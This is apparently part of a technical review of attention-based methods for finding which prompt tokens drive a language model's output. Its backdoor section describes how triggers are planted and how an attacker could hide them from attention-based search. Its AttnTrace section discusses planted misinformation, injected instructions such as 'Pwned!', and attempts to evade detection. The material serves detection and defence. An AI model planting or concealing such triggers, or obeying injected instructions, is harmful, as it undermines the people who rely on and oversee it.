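If attention to a token mattered for the output, moving attention should change it. In Dangal and Shakya's experiment, 16% to 24% more attention to function words and punctuation brought no overall benefit in three small models. A fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, seemed to get worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

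The 16% to 24% increase is relative, so the intervention was milder than it sounds. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average attention weight on these tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Dangal and Shakya added 2 to the attention scores, which would have multiplied a small weight by about seven if only one token had received it. The increase was probably so much smaller because all the function words got the same bonus, so the bonuses partly cancelled out.

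It is also unclear what outcome Dangal and Shakya measured. They report it as a change in "degradation", which the paper defines as the fall in average attention with distance. If they used the same definition here, they compared one measure of attention with another, and we can learn little about the model's predictions from the lack of an effect.

Their second test did measure behaviour. They placed four facts about people with invented names in a text and checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

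| Distance to the fact | Llama 3.2 1B: attention lost | Llama 3.2 1B: correct | OPT-1.3B: attention lost | OPT-1.3B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 45% | 35.5% | 38% | 36.0% |
| 50 tokens | 85% | 44.0% | 79% | 67.0% |
| 80 tokens | 90% | 58.5% | 82% | 84.0% |

Attention loss is measured relative to the weight at a distance of five tokens. Llama loses attention faster and does worse, as one would expect if attention mattered, so Dangal and Shakya are wrong to argue that the comparison between the models runs opposite to what attention would predict. Better evidence for their view comes from within each model, where retrieval improves with distance while average attention falls. They acknowledge that this evidence is confounded, because the facts are also further from each other at longer distances and so may be easier to tell apart.

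An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that moving attention can matter a great deal when the tokens hold a competing answer. They hid three sentences in a prompt, each with a different password. The model normally gave the first one. As they raised the attention scores of the second sentence, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook the first. They also took 50 mathematics problems that a model had got wrong because it misread the question, picked out the misread words by hand, and raised attention to them. By their count, the model then solved 45 of the 50. (That count may be too generous, since at least two of the six corrected solutions they print still end in a wrong answer.)

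These results are consistent with each other if the effect of attention depends on what a head copies from a token. Slightly more attention to every "of" and comma gives the model almost nothing new to copy, but the same extra attention to a rival password gives it another password to copy.

### The most attended message had no effect

In a small experiment, Santana and Vico (2026, *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*) gave an AI agent running Qwen3.5-4B tasks that required a command-line tool, but the tool always returned an error. After the model had failed at least five times and shown signs of growing uncertainty, they sent it one of five messages or none. They recorded how often it gave up, which is a sensible response to a broken tool. They also measured the attention from the last 50 generated tokens to the message, averaged over the heads of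 a single layer.

One reassuring message, written in the first person, told the model it could stop if it wanted. Another contained the same words in random order. The others were technical, impersonal or both. The table also lists the length of each message.

| Message | Words | Attention | Runs abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
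| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| The same words, shuffled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

Influence here is measured by intervention, comparing the model's behaviour with and without each message. The shuffled message got the most attention but did not change the model's behaviour. The message that worked got less attention than two others.

Santana and Vico attribute the order of the attention figures to how surprising the words are. But apart from the shuffled message, the order also matches message length, and a longer message has more tokens to receive attention. The dissociation is clear between the two messages with the same words, where length is not a confound.

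This evidence is limited. The attention figures come from 36 tasks and the abandonment rates from 50, all with one small model. Santana and Vico measured attention in only one of the model's eight full-attention layers. The attention figures for different messages come from different prompts, so they don't form a ranking within a prompt. Abandoning the task is only one possible effect, and the shuffled message may well have changed the probabilities of the next few tokens. If attention were used to make a shortlist, the shuffled message would be an ordinary false positive.

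### Backdoor triggers

Attention does much better at finding backdoor triggers. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a particular word, to some of the training texts and changes their labels. The trained model behaves normally on texts without the trigger, but gives the answer the attacker chose when the trigger appears. The planted trigger's influence can be checked by removing it from the text and seeing that the model gives the normal answer.

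Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that triggers consistently draw attention away from the words that would normally get it. In one example, a head in a film review classifier attends to "brilliant". When the trigger word "entirely" is added to the review, the head attends to "entirely" instead, and a separate attribution method also shows importance shifting from "brilliant" to "entirely". Other heads switch to the trigger from a separator or an unimportant word. Removing the heads that switch made the model more accurate on texts with a trigger, so these heads help the trigger take effect.

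The switch happens in particular heads, and averaging over all heads can hide it. Lyu also built an attack that trains some heads to attend to the trigger. It made nearly all the existing attacks more effective, but a measure of how concentrated attention is, averaged over all heads, did not reveal the attack. Someone looking for a trigger should therefore examine the most concentrated heads separately.

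Finding triggers is a favourable case for attention because a trigger is a short, unusual piece of text that training has tied directly to one output, so its effect depends little on relays or redundant copies. The models were also classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and similar designs, not current chat models. An attacker who expects an attention-based search could hide the trigger by training the model with a penalty like the one Pruthi and colleagues used.

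### Why the best single tokens may not make the best set

All of these tests score tokens one at a time. Even if each token's score were its exact measured influence, taking the top *k* could still give the wrong set.

*When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (Mirzanejad, 2026) shows this for a single attention head that is allowed to keep only some of the earlier positions, a common way to save memory. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with all positions and its predictions with only the kept ones. In a small constructed example, the head has four positions, each with a one-entry value vector, and its normal output is 2.15.

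| Position | Weight | Value | Output without it | Loss from deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.69 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −2 | 2.61 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.44 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.60 | 0.0137 |

Positions 4 and 1 matter most when deleted alone. But if the head keeps only those two and renormalises their weights, the output is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 2.7 + 0.2 \times 4}{0.7} = 3.07$$

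Keeping positions 4 and 3 gives 2.21, much closer to 2.15, and the loss is 133 times smaller. Positions 1 and 4 both have values above the average, so together they push the output too high. Position 3, the least important on its own, balances position 4. Mirzanejad proves there is no limit to how much worse the top-ranked pair can be than the best pair.

To see how often this happens in real models, Mirzanejad tested three models, using 30 prompts and two heads in one late layer for each, or 60 cases per model. In each case, the candidates were the 24 positions with the most attention. Mirzanejad evaluated all 10,626 possible sets of four candidates. The table compares the best set with the four positions that mattered most when deleted one at a time.

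| Model | Cases where the best set had at least 10% less loss | Median reduction in loss | Median reduction in absolute terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 55 of 60 | 93% | 0.0004 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 of 60 | 56% | 0.0002 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60 of 60 | 95% | 0.0025 |

The positions that scored best individually rarely formed the best set. The absolute differences were tiny, however, because the intervention affected one head in one layer. Keeping only the four top-ranked positions changed the model's most likely next token in 4 of the 180 cases.

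More accurate scores for single positions would not solve the problem. In a separate comparison on SmolLM2, Mirzanejad chose positions either by attention weight or by the exact effect of deleting each one. The exact scores led to a better set than attention weights in 38 of 120 cases, an equally good one in 34, and a worse one in 48. The comparison does not show whether low-attention positions mattered in the main experiment, where only the 24 most attended positions were candidates.

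A shortlist of prompt tokens is for testing deletions, not for deciding what a head may keep, but it has the same problem. In an invented example, A and B are two mentions of the same fact, and C and D are unrelated words that each matter a little:

| Tokens deleted | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0.1 |
| C or D alone | 0.5 |
| A and C, or any other mixed pair | 0.6 |
| C and D | 1.0 |
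| A and B | 3.5 |

A shortlist of two based on exact single deletions would contain C and D and miss the pair that matters most. No other fixed ranking fully solves this. Adding B is better than adding C if A is already in the set, but worse if D is there instead. A fixed ranking keeps B and C in the same order whatever else is in the set, so it can't be right in both cases. Mirzanejad proves that such reversals can occur for every set size from two upwards.

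This limits any top-*k* shortlist, whether the scores come from attention, gradients or ablation. We can use a shortlist to choose which tokens to test, but we shouldn't report the top *k* tokens as the *k* tokens that together account for the output. Finding that set requires testing combinations, and the shortlist has to be long enough to include tokens that affect the output only together with other tokens.

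Testing every combination is usually unnecessary. With four positions chosen out of 24, there are only 80 ways to swap one of them for one of the other 20. Where a clearly better set existed, the best single swap typically achieved 97% of the possible reduction in loss for SmolLM2, 96% for Gemma and 78% for Qwen. The same search would work with deleted prompt tokens, although nobody has shown that one swap gets as close to the best set in that case.

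The exact choice of positions also matters less with longer lists. In another experiment, Mirzanejad limited all heads in the last three full-attention layers to 128 of 2,048 positions during generation. Choosing the positions by attention gave an average loss of about 0.001 in all three models, compared with 0.04 to 0.26 for keeping the most recent ones. Even so, a search that tried at most eight swaps per case found a better set in 39 of 72 cases with lists of 128 or 256 positions.

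## Can attention be made into a more reliable shortlist?

Plain averaging counts every attention head equally, but only some heads attend to what the answer depends on. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the kicker's three field goals. Two other heads attended to unrelated parts of the report, and the average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Several recent methods try to use the same weights more effectively.

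### AT2: learning how much each head counts

AT2 gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$, which sets how much its attention counts. The score of a piece of text *s*, which can be a token or a whole sentence, is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A^{(l,h)}_s, \qquad A^{(l,h)}_s = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t \in Y} \sum_{j \in s} a^{(l,h)}_{tj}$$

If all the coefficients are equal, tokens rank as they do in the plain average. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so AT2 has to learn 1,024 numbers. It does so from ablations:

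1. Take 2,000 training prompts and let the model answer each one.
2. For each answer, hide a random half of the source text's tokens in all layers and heads, and compute how probable the original answer still is. Do this 32 times with different random halves.
3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that were left.
4. Starting from equal coefficients, adjust them until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the results.

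Hiding half the tokens at once helps when the prompt repeats information. If the prompt mentions France twice, a run that hides one mention also hides the other about half the time, so the effect of hiding both shows up.

Matching the predictions to the logit of the probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in step 4 also helps. In the earlier film review example, the logit is the score to which each of the two damning phrases added 5, so deleting one phrase lowers the logit by 5 but the log-probability by only 0.05. For long answers, whose probability is small, the logit and the log-probability are nearly the same.

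Training AT2 takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes, or a little under two hours at a tenth of a second each. The alternative is to fit a separate linear model for each answer, using new ablations each time. The same 64,000 passes are enough for 250 answers at 256 ablations each, or 2,000 answers at 32 each. AT2 therefore saves computation when explaining thousands of outputs from one model, but not when explaining a single output.

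### How well AT2 predicts ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. One is the top-*k* drop, here for the five highest-ranked pieces. The other, the linear datamodeling score, tests whether the scores predict the effect of removing arbitrary sets. For *m* random sets of kept pieces $S_1, \dots, S_m$, it is the rank correlation between the answer's actual probability and the sum of the scores:

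$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl( \bigl\{ p(Y \mid S_i) \bigr\}_{i=1}^{m},\; \Bigl\{ \sum_{s \in S_i} \tau_s \Bigr\}_{i=1}^{m} \Bigr)$$

For example, if three sentences have scores of 3, 1 and 0.5, the answer should be more probable with only the first sentence (3) than with only the other two (1 + 0.5 = 1.5). The top-*k* drop matters more for a shortlist, and it is the fairer test because AT2's training comes close to optimising the second measure directly.

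They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and questions about documents. They also tested a small DeepSeek model, attributing its final answers to its own written reasoning. AT2 consistently did better than the plain average and gradients. It did about as well as the separate linear models, which used up to 256 ablations per answer. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

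Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when it has to recompute the attention weights. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two passages out of several, keeping only the passages AT2 scored highest and asking the model again improved its answers more than choosing passages with the plain average or with 32 ablations per question.

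Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because their large coefficients for Phi are concentrated in the middle layers, so an average over all layers consists mostly of heads that predict little. In Llama, the large coefficients are spread more evenly over the layers, so an equal average loses less. If this is right, averaging only Phi's middle layers should recover much of the difference, which would be easy to test.

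AT2 has two limits that better coefficients can't remove. First, it adds up direct effects and ignores interactions between prompt tokens, so a word like "not" that acts through other words can still rank low. Second, a model uses attention to compute the probabilities of all likely continuations, not just the one it produced. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the evidence for "dog" will add false candidates to the shortlist for "cat".

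### AttnTrace: top tokens and random subsets

AttnTrace ranks whole texts, such as paragraphs or retrieved documents, and changes the plain average in two ways. First, it averages only the five most attended tokens in each text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, of which five get 0.02 each and the rest get 0.0005. Its plain average is about 0.0015, the same as for a text where every token gets 0.0015. Averaging only the top five separates them, giving 0.02 for the first text and 0.0015 for the second.

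Second, it deals with texts that compete for attention. Suppose a prompt contains ten texts. A and B both tell the model to output "Pwned!", and H is harmless. One head gives 0.8 of its attention to such instructions, shared equally if there are two. Another head always gives 0.6 to H, whatever H contains. With one token per text, the averages over the two heads are:

| Texts in the prompt | A | B | H |
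|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Without B | 0.40 | – | 0.30 |

H ranks first when both instructions are present, even though either instruction could have caused the output. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the texts. Here that is four of the ten texts, so a subset that contains A also contains B only a third of the time. Over the subsets that contain it, A averages 1/3 × 0.20 + 2/3 × 0.40 = 0.33, and both A and B move ahead of H.

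The second head is essential to this example. Within a single head, the softmax divides every weight by the same total, so sharing attention between A and B can't move either of them below a text with a lower attention score. The order changes only when we combine heads that split their attention with heads that don't. *AttnTrace* contains a proof that the weights have to shrink. If *m* important tokens have attention scores that differ by at most $\Delta$, the largest weight among them is at most

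$$\frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

which is 1/*m* when the scores are equal. But the proof doesn't show that the ranking gets worse.

The published formula also has a small flaw. It divides each text's total by 30 instead of by the number of subsets that contained the text. If two texts have the same average per draw but one was drawn 15 times and the other 10, the first scores 50% higher. Dividing by the number of draws would remove this noise.

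### Finding planted texts

The main test uses texts planted by an attacker. For HotpotQA, the attacker adds five texts with false information for each question, and the model reads the 50 texts retrieved by a search. For MuSiQue, another question-answering dataset, the attacker inserts a malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words, which are then split into 100-word passages. Each method must select five texts. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

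| Method | HotpotQA: precision / recall | Seconds | MuSiQue: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135.3 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 |
| Keeping only one text at a time | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 |
| Plain average | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 2.1 |
| AT2 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 2.6 |
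| Gradient | 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 8.8 |
| Removing one text at a time | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27.1 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 |

AttnTrace found more of the planted texts than TracLLM, which searches the prompt with many ablations, and took about a seventeenth of the time. Its accuracy advantage was large for false information but small for malicious instructions. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, both methods had a precision of 0.96.

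A much simpler method gives the model one text at a time and measures how probable the original answer is. On MuSiQue, it came close to AttnTrace in a fifth of the time, so attention adds little when each text could have caused the output alone. The simpler method should do worse when texts affect the output only in combination. In a test with pairs of such texts, AttnTrace found 98% to 99% of them.

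Removing one text at a time did worst on HotpotQA, because the other four planted texts still led to the same answer. But in a version of the MuSiQue test with three planted instructions, removing AttnTrace's five texts together cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. This is good evidence that the five texts contained what caused the output, although they also included harmless ones.

An attacker might try to write instructions that work without attracting attention. *AttnTrace* tests this with an automated search over the wording. To make evasion easier, the defender used attention from only one layer, but the method still ranked the planted text first in every successful attack. Pruthi and colleagues did hide influential words from attention, but they could retrain the model, whereas this attacker could change only the text.

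### Why AT2 did worse than the plain average

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found AT2 consistently better than the plain average, but in the table it trails the plain average on HotpotQA. *AttnTrace* attributes this to split attention and to coefficients that don't carry over between tasks. Split attention also affects the plain average, so it can't explain why AT2 does worse, but the coefficients might.

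Text length is another possible cause. AT2 adds up the attention to all of a text's tokens, while the plain average divides by the number of tokens, so AT2 favours long texts. With Llama, AT2 beat the plain average on all three datasets with malicious instructions, where all passages have 100 words, but trailed it on all three datasets with false information, where the texts can differ in length. Dividing AT2's scores by text length would show how much of the gap length explains.

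The two papers also count different things as correct. For Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a source matters if removing it makes the answer less probable, whereas *AttnTrace* counts a text as correct if the attacker planted it. If an attacker plants five interchangeable texts, each counts as correct in *AttnTrace*, but removing just one may not make the answer less probable. Each method can therefore be better on its own measure without the results conflicting. AT2 is the more natural choice for ranking single tokens by the effect of removing them. AttnTrace suits long prompts with several texts that could each have produced the output, provided one tests the selected texts together.

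### MACS: attention that persists across layers

Lan and colleagues developed a score called MACS, which favours tokens that get strong attention in every layer. For each prompt token *i*, it takes the largest attention weight from any head in a layer, then multiplies the results across layers:

$$C_i = \prod_{l} \Bigl( 0.8 \max_h a_i^{(l,h)} + 0.2 \Bigr)$$

The added 0.2 keeps a single layer with no attention from reducing the score to zero. For example, one token in a two-layer model might have maximum weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and another 1 and 0. Both average 0.5, but MACS gives the first 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second 1 × 0.2 = 0.20.

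On 350 questions about short passages, MACS scored 0.601 for ranking the words of the correct answer highly, compared with 0.147 for rollout and 0.565 for AttnLRP, a more complex method that needs a backward pass. However, Lan and colleagues scored each method at the generation step where it did best, and nobody could pick that step without already knowing the answer.

Their ablation test avoids this problem. They hid up to 20% of the tokens, starting with either the most or the least important, and compared the damage to the model's output. The difference in damage was 0.315 for MACS, 0.323 for AttnLRP and 0.082 for rollout. MACS slowed generation by about a quarter and raised peak memory from 16.1 to 18.0 gigabytes, while AttnLRP's peak was 24.1 gigabytes.

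Most of MACS's improvement over rollout remained when Lan and colleagues averaged over heads instead of picking the strongest one, with the score on the answer words falling only from 0.601 to 0.570. A more likely reason for the improvement is that MACS multiplies each token's own weights rather than whole attention matrices, so it avoids rollout's drift towards the first token. But an attention sink can also get strong attention in every layer. The tests ranked only the words of the passage, without special tokens or instructions, and anyone who makes a shortlist with MACS needs to exclude sinks in a similar way.

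### RCStat: choosing heads for each prompt

AT2 learns its coefficients once, from ablations. Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RCSTAT*, choose heads separately for each prompt and need no training. They use the attention scores before the softmax. For a given head, let *X* be the score between a random answer token and a random prompt token, and *Y* the score between two random answer tokens, the later one attending to the earlier. They rank heads by

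$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(X - Y,\, 0)\bigr]$$

Scores of *X* = 3 and *Y* = 1 count as 2 in this average, while *X* = 1 and *Y* = 4 count as 0. A head therefore ranks high if it often relates the answer more strongly to the prompt than to the rest of the answer. A single attention sink barely raises the average because it is only one of many prompt tokens.

One experiment used only the top 20 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and checked whether the highest-scoring passage was the one annotators had marked as the source.

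| Heads used | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 90.5% | 77.9% |
| Top 20 | 93.9% | 79.4% |
| Bottom 20 | 29.5% | 2.8% |

The statistic identifies useless heads very well, but leaving them out improves the average only slightly. The gain on VERI-GRAN could easily be chance, as that test used only 200 examples. Mahapatra and colleagues give no running times for attribution, though their approximation makes the computation grow roughly with prompt length times answer length. They also don't test whether removing the selected passages changes the output.

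### Grad-ELLM: adding gradients to attention

Attention weights show neither what a head copies nor whether it supports the word the model produced. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, add both with a gradient. In each layer, their method, Grad-ELLM, gives token *i* the score

$$H_i = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_i\,(g \cdot v_i)\bigr), \qquad g = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial o_t}$$

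Here $\ell_t$ is the model's score for the output token, $o_t$ is the output of the attention part of the layer, and $\lambda_i$ is the query-key score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The product $g \cdot v_i$ estimates how strongly token $i$'s value vector pushes the model towards this output. Like contribution weights, it depends on the length and direction of the value vector, but it measures direction relative to the answer. A token that supports "dog" should therefore score lower when the model wrote "cat". Taking the maximum with zero also removes tokens that count against the output, even though deleting them from the prompt would change the output's probability.

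Huang and Chan compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with five datasets. They noticed that earlier tests had favoured methods with high average scores, because those methods kept or removed more words, so they rescaled the scores to make each method keep or remove the same expected number of words. On average, removing the tokens that Grad-ELLM scored highly did the most damage on both models. On one model, the averages were 0.919 for Grad-ELLM, 0.768 for raw last-layer attention and 0.779 for random scores. But that lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without it, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 and raw attention 0.57. On the other model, the averages were 0.520 for Grad-ELLM, 0.507 for attention and 0.499 for random scores. When the high-scoring tokens were kept instead of removed, Grad-ELLM did slightly worse than raw attention on both models.

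These gains are too small and uneven to justify replacing AT2 or MACS, neither of which was in the comparison. Grad-ELLM also needs a backward pass for every output token it explains. More generally, Huang and Chan found that the methods they compared beat random scores only when more than about half of the tokens were kept or removed, which is discouraging for shortlists. However, they chose the tokens to keep or remove at random, with probabilities based on the scores, which is a weaker test of the top few tokens than deleting exactly those.

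### Shortlists from gradients alone

Bastings and Filippova preferred saliency methods, such as gradients, over attention. Gradients are competitive for short prompts. In Huang and Chan's test, which kept the important tokens, multiplying the gradient by the input was the only method to rank in the top three on both models.

Simple gradients do much worse than attention on long prompts. In the three tests with malicious instructions, only 5% to 8% of the texts that gradients ranked highest were planted, compared with 72% to 81% for the plain average of attention. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' password test, where gradients did worse than AT2 at every prompt length. *AttnTrace* suggests that gradients are noisy, especially over long texts.

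Integrated gradients reduce some of this noise but need more passes through the model. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ablations in two small reasoning models. The models judged who was at fault in an ethical dilemma, with or without a hint in the prompt that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit the model's vectors at every position in a middle layer, so that the model behaved as if the hint had been added or removed. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each position's edit mattered, then switched off single edits to measure their real effects.

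Within a text, the median rank correlation between the estimates and the real effects was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when edits were ranked by size alone. These are decent results, but they come from only ten positions per text, the five with the largest estimates and five chosen at random. The correlation over all positions would probably be lower, because ordering hundreds of positions with similar, tiny effects is harder than telling large effects from small ones. That wouldn't hurt a shortlist much, but the experiment can't show how many influential positions the top five missed, and it measured the effects of editing internal vectors, not of deleting prompt tokens.

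Im and colleagues also found that many of the highest estimates fell on line breaks, indentation and punctuation. In the Gemma model, 29.5% of four-space indents were among the top 5% of positions. When they replaced the original model's vectors at such positions and at the question, the model's outputs moved towards what it would have produced without the hint. Filler tokens, like Qwen3's template tokens, are therefore safer to test than to discard.
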